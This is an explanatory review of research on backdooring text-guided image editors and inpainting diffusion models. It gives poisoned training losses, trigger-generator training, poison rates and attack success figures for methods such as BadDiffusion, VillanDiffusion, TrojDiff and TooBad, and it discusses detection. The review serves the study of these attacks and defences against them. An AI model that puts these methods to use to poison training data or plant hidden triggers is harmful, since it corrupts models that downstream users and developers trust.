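# Backdoor attacks on text-guided image editing and inpainting with diffusion models

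## What is a text-guided image editor, and what does it mean to backdoor one?

A text-guided image editor is a program that takes a picture and some text and returns an altered picture. For example, given a photo of a street and the text "make it snow", it returns the same street covered in snow. Many of these editors are diffusion models, which are machine-learning systems that make pictures by gradually removing noise. There are two main kinds of editor. An inpainting model fills in a region that the user has masked off, guided by the text. An instruction-following editor takes the whole picture and a written instruction, and needs no mask.

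Backdooring such a model means training a hidden behaviour into it that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. For nearly all users, a backdoored editor that is asked to add snow to a photo of a street does so. But if the photo or the instruction contains the trigger, the editor returns something the attacker chose in advance, such as a picture of a cat. Researchers first showed this on unconditional models, which generate pictures from random noise alone. An attacker has more options with an editor, because it accepts both words and a picture, and designs differ in how the picture reaches the model.

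### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most later work builds on the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, described. Training starts from an ordinary picture $x_0$ and buries it in Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) over $T$ steps; they used 1,000. There is no need to add the noise step by step, since a single formula gives $x_t$, the picture after $t$ steps, directly:

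$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. The street looks slightly grainy early on, and practically nothing of it remains by the last step.

The denoiser is a neural network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, that receives the noisy picture and the step number and has to predict the noise. Its training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over pictures, steps and draws of noise:

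$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Ho and colleagues derived this from a longer objective that gives different steps different weights, and found that dropping the weights produced better pictures.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it asks the denoiser for a prediction, subtracts a scaled portion of it, and adds back a little fresh noise:

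$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad b_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

In this formula, $\hat\epsilon$ is the denoiser's prediction and $b_t$ sets how much of it to subtract. The value $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture step $t$ keeps, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these values up to $t$. The fresh noise is $z$, and $\sigma_t$ is its size. Faster samplers skip many steps and can use the same trained denoiser, as Truong, Dang and Le explain in their survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024).

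The loss doesn't measure whether a picture is good or appropriate. The denoiser learns to recover whatever pictures the trainer adds noise to, and a backdoor exploits this.

### Encoders, text and guidance

Running this process on every pixel of a large photo takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduces it by running the process on a compressed version of the image. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image into a latent, $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, a grid of numbers with far fewer positions than the image has pixels. At a reduction factor of 8, a photo of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The denoiser trains and runs on latents with the same loss, and a decoder turns the final latent back into pixels. The encoder and decoder need training only once, and many different diffusion models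 can then share them, which also makes them a possible way in for an attacker.

Words come in through a text encoder, a language network that converts "make it snow" into a list of vectors. In the design of Rombach and colleagues the denoiser consults these vectors through cross-attention. Each position in the latent produces a query $Q$, each piece of the text produces a key $K$ and a value $V$, and the layer computes

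$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The result is a blend of the text values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. In this way "snow" can weigh heavily on the road and the roofs and lightly on a shop window.

The usual remedy for a model that follows its text too loosely is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training they dropped the conditioning at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a condition $c$ and without one ($\varnothing$). During sampling they exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. In the notation that later papers prefer:

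$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

A guidance scale $s$ of 1 gives the plain conditional prediction. Larger values make the image follow the text more closely but reduce the variety of results. The overview *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off.

### How the photo gets in

The commonest arrangement in the backdoor literature on editors feeds the photo to the denoiser as extra input channels. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, took Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, and widened its first layer so that it accepts two latents stacked together: the noisy one under construction and the clean latent of the user's photo. That photo is the conditioning image. The new weights start at zero, so at first the widened network behaves just like the old one, and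 training then teaches it to use the photo. The loss keeps its form and gains two inputs, the photo $c_I$ and the instruction $c_T$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal{E}(c_I),c_T)\rVert^2\right]$$

The noisy latent $z_t$ now comes from the correctly edited picture. Training therefore requires triples of photo, instruction and result, which rarely occur naturally, so Brooks and colleagues generated them. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 700 hand-written examples, used it to produce more than 450,000 instructions with captions for the pictures before and after editing, and generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) calls the resulting model the first editor that learned to follow human instructions, such as "Remove the hat", whereas earlier editors expected a description of the finished picture.

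With two conditions, guidance needs two scales, $s_I$ for the photo and $s_T$ for the instruction:

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde\epsilon ={}& \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing) \\ &+ s_I\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\big) \\ &+ s_T\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,c_T)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)\big)\end{aligned}$$

To apply the instruction "make it snow" to a street photo, the editor compresses the photo with the image encoder and converts the instruction with the text encoder. The sampler starts from a latent of pure noise. At every step, the denoiser makes three predictions, one with neither input, one with only the photo, and one with both, and the sampler combines them to remove some of the noise. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into an image of the street in snow. A trigger in the photo enters two of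 the three predictions, while a trigger in the instruction can enter only one.

Inpainting models use extra channels as well. Earlier methods inpainted with an ordinary diffusion model by overwriting the known part of the picture, after each step, with a copy of the original at the same noise level. The denoiser therefore never received a clean view of the surroundings, which sometimes left visible artifacts at the edges of the filled region. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) instead retrained their model for inpainting. They erased random regions of the training pictures and added four input channels, three for the colours of what remained and one for the mask. To get snow from such a model, the user masks the road and pavement and writes what should appear there, such as "a road covered in snow".

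A second method, *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), needs no retraining. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the photo and has the model denoise the result. On a scale where 0 leaves the input untouched and 1 replaces it with pure noise, Meng and colleagues found that values between 0.3 and 0.6 suited most reasonable inputs. More noise gives a more realistic picture that resembles the original less. Their own inputs were mostly rough strokes of colour, and they used no text. Later users applied the method to text-to-image models, usually with a prompt that describes the desired picture, such as "a street in the snow". Because the denoiser receives the photo only with noise added, a faint trigger would probably work less well than in InstructPix2Pix, where the denoiser also receives a clean copy of the photo at every step.

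Recent editors have replaced the older convolutional denoiser with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which works on sequences of tokens. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, cut the latent of the user's photo into tokens and append them to the tokens of the picture under construction. A shift in the position labels keeps the two sets apart. They also tried stacking the latents as channels, and it did worse in early experiments. One of their demonstrations is close to the running example: they turn a street portrait wintry with the words "it's now snowing, everything is covered in snow". The loss differs a little from the one above. The noisy latent is a straight-line mixture, $z_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the direction from picture to noise:

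$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(z_t,t,y,c) - (\epsilon - x)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $x$ is the latent of the correct result, $y$ the photo and $c$ the instruction. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026), a paper from September 2026, builds on the same FLUX family. Its editor uses two text encoders, CLIP and T5, and joins the source latent to the noisy one as context.

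### What a backdoor changes

Truong and colleagues define the trigger as the input that activates a backdoor and the target as the output that follows. In an editor, the trigger can be in the instruction, the photo or both. The target can be one fixed picture or a change in how the editor behaves. *TrojanEdit* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried both kinds of target, using pictures of a cat and a girl as the fixed pictures and a black-and-white look as the change of style.

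A clean training example pairs a street photo and the instruction "make it snow" with a picture of the same street in snow, and the trainer adds noise to the snowy picture. A poisoned example has the trigger in its input and the attacker's target, a cat, in place of the correct result, so the trainer adds noise to the cat picture instead. The denoiser minimises the same squared error in both cases, so it learns to produce a proper edit when the trigger is absent and the cat when it is present. The poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. Guo and colleagues set it at 4%. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 10%, or about 1,000 of their 10,000 training pairs.

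*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) calls the attacker's two aims specificity and utility. Specificity means that the trigger reliably produces the target. Utility means that the model works as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent, since users would otherwise stop using the model before the trigger appeared.

### Who attacks, and who supplies the trigger

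Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both assume an attacker who supplies a finished model and has controlled all of its training, including the data and the loss. Most people can't afford to train an editor, so they download one. Li and colleagues assume the user has full access to the downloaded model and some clean pictures to test it on. These tests will not reveal the backdoor, because clean pictures do not contain the trigger.

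A weaker attacker can only poison training data. Truong and colleagues point out that because developers gather large training sets from many open sources, somebody could slip altered examples into a reputable organisation's data. This attacker cannot change the loss or the training schedule, which looks like a serious limitation. Chen and colleagues describe their attack on InstructPix2Pix as data poisoning, but their best results depend on an additional loss term that compares the decoded output with the desired picture. When they trained with only the ordinary denoising loss, the share of triggered photos that produced the target fell from 95.6% to 62.4% with one hidden watermark as the trigger, and from 89.4% to 34.2% with another. These three papers therefore provide much stronger evidence of a threat from a malicious supplier of editors than from a stranger who contributes bad data.

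Someone, possibly the attacker, must also present the trigger once the model is in use. Truong and colleagues imagine an attacker who backdoors an organisation's model with violent or otherwise sensitive targets, then publishes the trigger so that anyone can make the model produce them. This would mainly damage the organisation's reputation, since a person who wants a particular offensive picture has easier ways to get it.

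Alternatively, the user may not know that the trigger is there. With text, this happens when the trigger is something people type anyway. Truong and colleagues give the example of a model that draws Starbucks imagery whenever a prompt contains the word "coffee". With pictures, it happens when someone edits a photo found online that already carries a hidden mark. Chen and colleagues describe a benign version, in which the owner of a photo marks it before uploading to effectively prevent anyone else from editing it with a backdoored editor. An attacker could spread marked photos in the same way. Both versions work only if the person editing the photo uses an editor with the matching backdoor.

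That last condition separates a backdoor from an adversarial picture. In an adversarial attack, the attacker doesn't change the model, but adds a small disturbance to the picture, computed to exploit weaknesses the model already has, so that the model produces garbage or something unwanted. Artists can use the same technique to stop a model from learning their style. The two attacks can look alike. Li and colleagues also compute a faint disturbance for each photo, but theirs is a backdoor trigger because they trained the model to respond to it. If a clean copy of the editor exists, one can run the suspect photo through both editors. If only the suspect editor goes wrong, the cause is its training.

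### How researchers score an attack

Papers on backdoored editors report some mixture of the following measures.

- Attack success rate (ASR): the share of triggered inputs that produce the target.
- Error attack rate (EAR): the share of clean inputs that produce the target by mistake. An ASR means little without it. When Guo and colleagues applied BadT2I, an attack designed for text-to-image generators, to InstructPix2Pix, both rates came out at 30%, so the trigger made no difference.
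- Mean squared error (MSE): the average squared difference, pixel by pixel, between the output and the target picture. For triggered inputs, a low value means that the attack worked.
- Fréchet inception distance (FID): a comparison of the overall statistics of a large batch of generated pictures with those of real ones, as measured by an image-recognition network. Lower is better.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity): the distance between two individual pictures according to a network tuned to human judgements of likeness. Lower means more alike.
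- CLIP similarity: a score from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. Researchers use it to compare an edited picture with the original, with a caption of the intended result, or to check that the picture changed in the direction that the text did.

Similarity to the original is an imperfect measure of editing quality, because an editor that ignored "make it snow" and returned the photo unchanged would get a perfect score. Guo and colleagues nonetheless treat a higher value as a sign of better editing.

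ASR figures from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers use different criteria for producing the target. Guo and colleagues used a trained image classifier that recognised target pictures with more than 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues counted a success whenever the MSE fell below 0.1. Li and colleagues report only the average MSE for their inpainting model, not a success rate, so readers can't tell whether a few triggered photos failed completely or all of them came out slightly wrong.

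## How did backdoors move from noise-to-image models to editing?

The earliest backdoor attacks on the denoiser itself targeted unconditional models. These models accept neither a photo nor text, so the attacker could put a trigger only in the noise. Later attacks put the trigger in the caption, and then in the user's photo. Each move also changed what the denoiser has to learn.

### A trigger in the starting noise

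*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced an attack called BadDiffusion. A clean model starts every picture from noise whose values average zero. In BadDiffusion, an attacker adds a pattern to that noise, such as a small stop sign, and the backdoored model then produces the attacker's target, such as a picture of a hat. The model still produces ordinary pictures from ordinary noise.

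Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photos. They fine-tuned a public model that Google had trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). With the stop sign as the trigger and the hat as the target, the MSE between the clean model's output and the hat was 0.241. It fell to 0.080 at a poison rate of 5%, 0.0043 at 10% and 0.0005 at 20%. Chou and colleagues conclude that 5% is enough in most settings, but that seems generous. With a grey box as the trigger, the MSE was still 0.158 at 5% and fell below 0.01 only at 10%.

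The backdoor did not degrade the model's ordinary images. At a 10% poison rate, with the stop sign as the trigger and the hat as the target, FID improved from 14.83 to 7.57, so someone who downloaded the model and checked its quality would have preferred it to the original. The attack also worked on a model that generates 256 by 256 pixel faces, with eyeglasses as the trigger and a cat as the target, but it needed a 20% poison rate.

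### How training leads shifted noise to the target

To create this backdoor, the attacker has to both poison the pictures and change how training adds noise. The equations are simplest in Li and colleagues' version for unconditional models. Let $y$ be the target, $d$ the trigger, $e$ the random noise and $a$ the cumulative schedule $\bar\alpha_t$.

Ordinary training would turn the target into $\sqrt{a}\,y + \sqrt{1-a}\,e$. As $a$ falls, the average of this mixture slides from $y$ to zero. The attacker wants it to slide from $y$ to $d$ instead, so that noise containing the trigger becomes the natural starting point for the target. One way to get this is to subtract $d$ from the target, add noise in the ordinary way, and then add $d$ back:

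$$x_t - d = \sqrt{a}\,(y-d) + \sqrt{1-a}\,e$$

Rearranging gives the shifted process:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,y + (1-\sqrt{a})\,d + \sqrt{1-a}\,e$$

When $a$ is close to 1, this is the target. When $a$ is close to 0, it is $d + e$, which is random noise with the trigger added.

The attacker must also change what the denoiser predicts. Whoever downloads the model will use a standard sampler, which assumes that the noise is centred on zero. If the denoiser predicted only the random noise $e$, the sampler would remove that noise but leave the trigger in the picture and amplify it at every step. The denoiser must therefore predict part of the trigger as though it were noise.

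The size of that part follows from the sampler's own formula. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, moves from schedule value $a$ to the next value $a'$ like this:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a'}\,\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{a}} + \sqrt{1-a'}\,\hat\epsilon$$

Suppose $x_t$ is the shifted mixture at $a$, and the result has to be the shifted mixture at $a'$. Solving for the prediction gives $\hat\epsilon = e + \zeta_t d$, where

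$$\zeta_t = \frac{\sqrt{a'}-\sqrt{a}}{\sqrt{a'}\sqrt{1-a}-\sqrt{a}\sqrt{1-a'}}$$

For small steps, $\zeta_t$ is very close to $\sqrt{1-a}$. The denoiser thus has to remove the trigger mostly in the early, noisy stages of generation. For a poisoned example the loss is

$$\lVert e + \zeta_t d - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

and clean examples keep the ordinary loss. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model this way with a poison rate of 5% and a trigger faint enough to pass for ordinary noise. The MSE from the target was 0.0031, and FID was 11.76, against 12.80 for a clean model.

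### The attacker has to anticipate the sampler

The original BadDiffusion loss has the same form, but its correction for the trigger is only about half as large. Chou and colleagues derived the loss for the original sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step. The attack mostly failed with the faster, deterministic samplers that many users prefer.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) showed in *VillanDiffusion* that samplers that add fresh noise give the denoiser's prediction twice as much weight as deterministic samplers do. A deterministic sampler therefore needs a correction twice as large to remove the same trigger. Their framework has a setting for the sampler's randomness, and BadDiffusion is the special case for samplers that add noise.

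They tested this with DDIM, a sampler whose randomness the user can adjust. The trigger was again the stop sign, the target was the hat, and the poison rate was 20%. With no randomness, the BadDiffusion model had an MSE of 0.236, about as far from the hat as a clean model, while a VillanDiffusion model trained for deterministic samplers had an MSE of 0.00004. At full randomness, BadDiffusion came closer to the hat, with an MSE of 0.019 compared with 0.146 for VillanDiffusion. A backdoor trained for one type of sampler can therefore fail when the user picks the other.

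Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, put the correction in the sampler instead. They blend the trigger with the noise, shrinking the noise to make room for it. If $\gamma$ is the share of noise in the blend, the noising process becomes

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,y + \sqrt{1-a}\,\big(\gamma e + (1-\gamma)d\big)$$

The denoiser still learns to predict plain $e$, and a modified sampler accounts for the trigger. This narrows the threat, because the attacker has to run that sampler to activate the backdoor. Users who run the standard sampler on ordinary noise get only normal images.

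TrojDiff allows more varied targets. The attacker can choose a class of pictures that the model already generates, a class it was never meant to generate, or one particular picture, such as Mickey Mouse. On a set of celebrity faces, the ASR reached 96.9% for a class the model already generated. For classes it was not meant to generate, the ASR was always above 98%, and for single pictures the MSE was around 0.0001. A class is harder to spot as a target than a single picture because the triggered outputs vary.

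### From the noise to the caption and the photo

*VillanDiffusion* also contains an attack with no trigger in the noise. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that a chosen word at the end of any caption produced the target picture. They left the text encoder alone and trained a small set of additional weights in the diffusion model. If $c'$ is the encoded caption with the trigger word, the loss for a poisoned example is

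$$\lVert e - \epsilon_\theta(\sqrt{a}\,y+\sqrt{1-a}\,e,\;t,\;c')\rVert^2$$

The shift and the correction are no longer used. Training adds noise to the target image as it does to any other, and only the caption distinguishes a poisoned example from a clean one.

This works only if the trigger changes the encoded caption enough for the denoiser to distinguish it from a clean one. The made-up word "mignneko" worked well on both datasets tested. "Anonymous" worked on captions of faces but badly on a set of 833 Pokémon pictures, where adding it made little difference to the encoded captions. In such cases the model tended to produce the target for clean captions too, which would quickly expose the attack.

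Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text, so this was not yet an attack on an editor. Li and colleagues took that step in 2024 with a text-guided inpainting model, using a faint trigger that a second network computes for each masked photo. Below, their loss for poisoned examples in an unconditional model stands above their loss for the inpainting model:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{noise}} &= \lVert e+\zeta_t d-\epsilon_\theta(\sqrt{a}\,y+(1-\sqrt{a})\,d+\sqrt{1-a}\,e,\;t)\rVert^2\\
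L_{\text{photo}} &= \lVert e-\epsilon_\theta(\sqrt{a}\,y+\sqrt{1-a}\,e,\;t,\;\tilde{x}+d,\;M,\;c)\rVert^2
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the masked photo, $M$ the mask and $c$ the text. In the upper loss, $d$ appears in both the noisy picture and the denoiser's target, while in the lower loss it appears only in the conditioning image.

As in any poisoned example, the noised image is the attacker's target instead of the correct result. The denoiser learns to produce that target whenever the masked photo contains the trigger, regardless of the text prompt.

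For example, take a single pixel with target value $y = 1$, trigger $d = 0.2$ and schedule value $a = 0.25$, so that $\sqrt{a} = 0.5$. With the trigger in the noise, the average value of the noisy pixel is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. With the trigger in the photo, the average is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, the same as in ordinary training on the same picture.

| For this one pixel | Trigger in the noise | Trigger in the photo |
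|---|---|---|
| Average of the noisy pixel at $a = 0.25$ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Spread of the random noise (standard deviation) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| What the denoiser has to predict | about $e + 0.17$ | $e$ |
| Average at the start of generation, $a \approx 0$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| Change to the conditioning image | there is none | 0.2 added |

### What the difference means for attackers and defenders

A backdoor triggered by the starting noise is hard to activate, because the user's software normally draws that noise from a random number generator and the user never handles it. The attacker must control the software, supply the noise or run the model. A trigger in a photo is much easier to deliver, because people routinely edit pictures they got from somebody else.

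The photo version should also be less sensitive to the choice of sampler. Its denoiser predicts ordinary noise for both poisoned and clean examples, so it needs no correction matched to the sampler's randomness. A sampler that produces good edits should therefore produce the target equally well.

Attacking an editor can also require less access to training. Someone who only contributes pictures to a training set can't change how the trainer adds noise, so they can't carry out the noise-based attacks in BadDiffusion or VillanDiffusion. But a poisoned example for an editor is a photo, some text and a wrong result, and a trainer could add noise to it in the ordinary way without noticing anything odd. Li and colleagues' attack still needs control of training, because they train the network that makes the triggers alongside the denoiser. The hidden-watermark attack on InstructPix2Pix suggests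 that poisoned data alone can be enough, since it still worked with only the ordinary loss, though much less reliably.

But a trigger for an editing model is harder to design. It has to work in photos of every kind, under different masks and instructions, without looking suspicious to a user who is about to examine the picture closely.

A defender can easily block a trigger in the noise by generating the noise with trusted software and accepting none from anyone else. The backdoor remains in the model, but nothing activates it. An editing service cannot block triggers in photos this way, because it has to accept photos from its users.

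A trigger in the noise also leaves a statistical trace. A shift of 0.2 is invisible in one pixel, because the random noise has a standard deviation of 1 at the start of generation. But a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and if the trigger raised all of them by 0.2, their average would rise by about 11 times its own standard deviation. Real triggers are less uniform, so a defender would need to find the pattern first. Some trigger inversion methods search for such a shift. Li and colleagues point out that the inpainting attack doesn't produce one.

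### Filling gaps without text

Chou and colleagues ran an experiment with BadDiffusion that falls between these two cases. They used an unconditional model to repair damaged pictures, which is a form of inpainting that uses no text.

Chou and colleagues backdoored a CIFAR-10 model at a poison rate of 10%, with a stop sign as the trigger, and had it repair pictures they had damaged in three ways. For "blur", despite the name, they added random noise. For "line" and "box", they removed parts of the picture for the model to fill in. They used 2,048 pictures and 400 sampling steps per repair. The model repaired pictures without the stop sign and produced the backdoor's target when the stop sign was present. The metric they name for this test, LPIPS, was used to judge the quality of the repairs, so it doesn't measure how often the trigger worked.

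The experiment resembles an attack on an editor in that the trigger is in a picture the user supplies, but the attack still works by shifting the noise. An unconditional denoiser takes only the noisy picture and the step number as inputs, so the damaged photo can reach it only as part of the noisy picture. A text-guided inpainting model receives the photo through separate channels, where it stays free of noise at every step.

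BadDiffusion's training helps explain why the trigger carries over. It shifts the noise towards a whole training photo with the trigger stamped on it, whereas the description above used Li and colleagues' simpler formula, which shifts the noise towards the trigger alone. The denoiser is therefore trained to turn noisy photos that contain a stop sign into the target, and its input is similar when it repairs a damaged photo.

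For *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues repeated the test with faster samplers, 50 steps and 1,024 pictures, and measured the distance from the target. These are the MSE values for one of the samplers, UniPC, at a poison rate of 20%:

| Damage | Shoe target: clean model | Shoe target: backdoored | Hat target: clean model | Hat target: backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.297 | 0.0013 | 0.285 | 0.0016 |
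| Line | 0.303 | 0.0028 | 0.283 | 0.0023 |
| Box | 0.334 | 0.0317 | 0.304 | 0.0216 |

The trigger worked in all three cases, but the error was roughly ten times larger for a missing box than for a missing line. Poisoning more of the data did not reliably fix this. At a poison rate of 50%, the error for the box fell to 0.0050 with the hat but was still 0.0329 with the shoe. Perhaps the box sometimes covered part of the stop sign, or left less of the picture for the model to work from. This weakness could matter for editing, because users of inpainting tools usually mask a solid region.

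The test has other limits as a guide to modern editors. The pictures are tiny, and the stop sign occupies a square covering almost a fifth of each one, so any user would notice it. Because the model takes no text input, the test can't show whether a trigger would override a request for a snowy road. These earlier results are therefore compatible with Li and colleagues' claim to be the first to backdoor text-guided editing and inpainting.

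### Attacks on unconditional models in 2026

Research on triggers in the noise has continued, mainly to make the attacks easier to train and harder to detect. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, noticed that some triggers are much easier to train into a model than others. Before changing the model, they search for a faint pattern that, when added to the starting noise, already pushes the clean model's output towards the target. They then plant the backdoor with VillanDiffusion's noising process, and training has less to change because the pattern already has part of the intended effect.

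They compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10, with the hat as the target:

| Poison rate | ASR of VillanDiffusion | ASR of TooBad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 0.2% is only 100 of them. At a poison rate of 5%, TooBad reached a near-perfect ASR within three to five epochs, whereas Truong and Le report that older attacks needed 30 to 50 epochs or more. Finding the trigger took about five minutes. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion, three defences that try to reconstruct triggers from the noise, detected none of the TooBad models.

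TooBad's low poison rate is less of a practical advance than Truong and Le suggest. They argue that attackers can usually alter only a small fraction of the training data, but TooBad also requires shifting the noising process and altering the loss. Anyone who can change those already controls the training and can poison as many examples as they like. For such an attacker, a low poison rate is useful because it shortens training, does less damage to the model's ordinary pictures and makes the trigger harder to find.

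The low poison rates also don't necessarily carry over to editors. Truong and Le's main experiments all put the trigger in the starting noise, and the attacks on InstructPix2Pix described earlier used poison rates of at least 4%.

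## How is an inpainting model backdoored through the picture it is given?

The user of a text-guided inpainting model supplies a photo with a region erased, a mask that marks the region, and text describing what should fill it. In the attack Li and colleagues demonstrated in 2024, the trigger is a faint pattern in the unerased part of the photo. Suppose someone erases the road from a street photo and asks for "a road covered in snow". The backdoored model produces a street with a snowy road if the photo is clean, but if the photo contains the trigger, it produces a picture of a hat regardless of the text.

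Li et al. and Guo et al. both claim to be the first to backdoor an image editor, but none of the four editors Guo et al. attacked works by filling a masked region.

The pattern must be too faint for the user to notice but distinct enough for the denoiser to respond to it in any photo. Li and colleagues trained a second neural network to produce such a pattern for each photo.

### Two networks that train in turn

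This second network, the trigger generator $g$, takes the masked photo $\tilde{x}$, the mask $M$ and the target picture $y$, and outputs a trigger $d$ of the same size as the photo. Training alternates between the generator and the denoiser. Li and colleagues describe this as a bi-level optimisation, where one optimisation problem is nested inside another.

The inner problem improves the generator while the denoiser stays fixed. The program adds the trigger to the masked photo, runs the sampler to get a finished picture, and measures how far that picture is from the target:

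$$\min_g\ \lVert S(\epsilon_\theta;\ \tilde{x}+d,\ M,\ c)-y\rVert^2,\qquad d=g(\tilde{x},M,y),\qquad \max_i |d_i|\le C$$

Here $S$ is the whole sampling process, $c$ is the text and $C$ is the size limit, which applies to each colour value separately. With $C=0.04$, the generator may change every value in the photo by up to 0.04, and the program trims any excess.

This inner step takes a lot of computation. To learn from an error in the finished picture, the program must trace it back through every sampling step, keeping all the intermediate results in memory. That is impractical for 1,000 steps, so Li and colleagues used a fast sampler with only five.

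The outer problem is to train the denoiser while the generator stays fixed. The loss is the one given earlier for a trigger in the photo, and each poisoned example contains the generator's current trigger. The generator then trains further against the updated denoiser, and the cycle repeats.

At the start of training, the generator can exploit only weaknesses that the denoiser already has, much as an adversarial attack does. As training continues, the denoiser presumably becomes more sensitive to the kind of pattern the generator produces, so a fainter pattern is enough. In their later attack on unconditional models, Truong and Le separate the two steps by searching for a good trigger before training the model to respond to it.

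An attack on an editor may not need a trigger generator trained in this way. Chen and colleagues hid their triggers with ready-made watermarking networks, without training them alongside the editor, and their attack on InstructPix2Pix still succeeded with most marked photos. Learning a trigger for each picture may be more useful for keeping the trigger secret.

Some evidence for this comes from *GoodDiffusion*, in which Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained image-restoration models, including inpainting models that take no text prompt, to work only on photos that carry the owner's mark and to return a warning picture otherwise. A fixed patch of noise worked as the mark. It gave somewhat worse pictures in inpainting than marks that a network computed for each photo, but better ones when enlarging small photos or sharpening blurred ones.

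The larger difference appeared in a simulated theft, where a thief who has the model but not the mark searches for one pattern that unlocks the model for any photo. The search found a substitute for the fixed mark that unlocked 69% of the inpainting outputs, but it unlocked none when the marks were picture-specific. This is a good reason to expect picture-specific triggers to be hard to reconstruct, but only for a searcher who assumes that one pattern fits every photo.

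### Why the trigger stops at the edge of the hole

Every value in the erased region of the masked photo is exactly zero, so a very simple check for other values there could reveal tampering. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the generator's output by the mask, which is 1 where the photo remains and 0 where the user erased it. This makes the trigger zero throughout the erased region.

The attacker can't rely on any particular part of the photo, because the user might erase it. During training, each example gets a new random mask, either a rectangle or a free-form shape, to imitate what users draw. If every mask had the same shape, the two networks could learn a trigger that works only around that hole.

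Li and colleagues say that the hat appears with masks of any shape. Their figures are averages over all the masks, so they don't show whether the attack weakens as the hole grows and leaves less room for the trigger. It may well weaken, since in the text-free repair test for *VillanDiffusion* the trigger worked less well with a missing box than with a missing line.

### Why the text has to stop mattering

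An inpainting model has learned to follow its text, and classifier-free guidance makes it follow the text more closely. The attacker wants the hat to appear for every prompt, so the denoiser has to make the same prediction with the text as without it whenever the trigger is present:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\tilde{x}+d,M,c)=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\tilde{x}+d,M,\varnothing)$$

Call the left side $\epsilon_c$ and the right side $\epsilon_\varnothing$. With a guidance scale of $s$, the sampler uses

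$$\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

If the two predictions agree, the bracket is zero, so guidance changes nothing and the attack works at any guidance scale the user chooses. If they differ slightly, guidance magnifies the difference. Suppose that the prediction for one pixel is 0.50 without the text and 0.52 with it. At a scale of 5, the sampler uses 0.50 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.60, so a gap of 0.02 becomes an error of 0.10, and this can happen at every step.

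Training pushes the predictions with and without text together because the text never helps the denoiser with a poisoned example. The photo contains the trigger and the picture under the noise is always the hat, whatever the caption. Li and colleagues also replace the text with an empty string half the time. When they train the generator, they sample either with or without the text and don't use guidance.

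The paper doesn't report how closely the two predictions agreed after training, or how well the attack worked at different guidance scales. The evidence that the text stopped mattering is therefore indirect, since it rests on the outputs being close to the hat on average.

### What the experiment found

Li and colleagues followed the inpainting design of GLIDE. They fine-tuned the model for five epochs on about 10,000 pictures, each 64 by 64 pixels, from MS COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos. This took about 30 minutes on one graphics card. They limited the trigger's size to 0.04 and tested the fine-tuned model on about 40,000 pictures.

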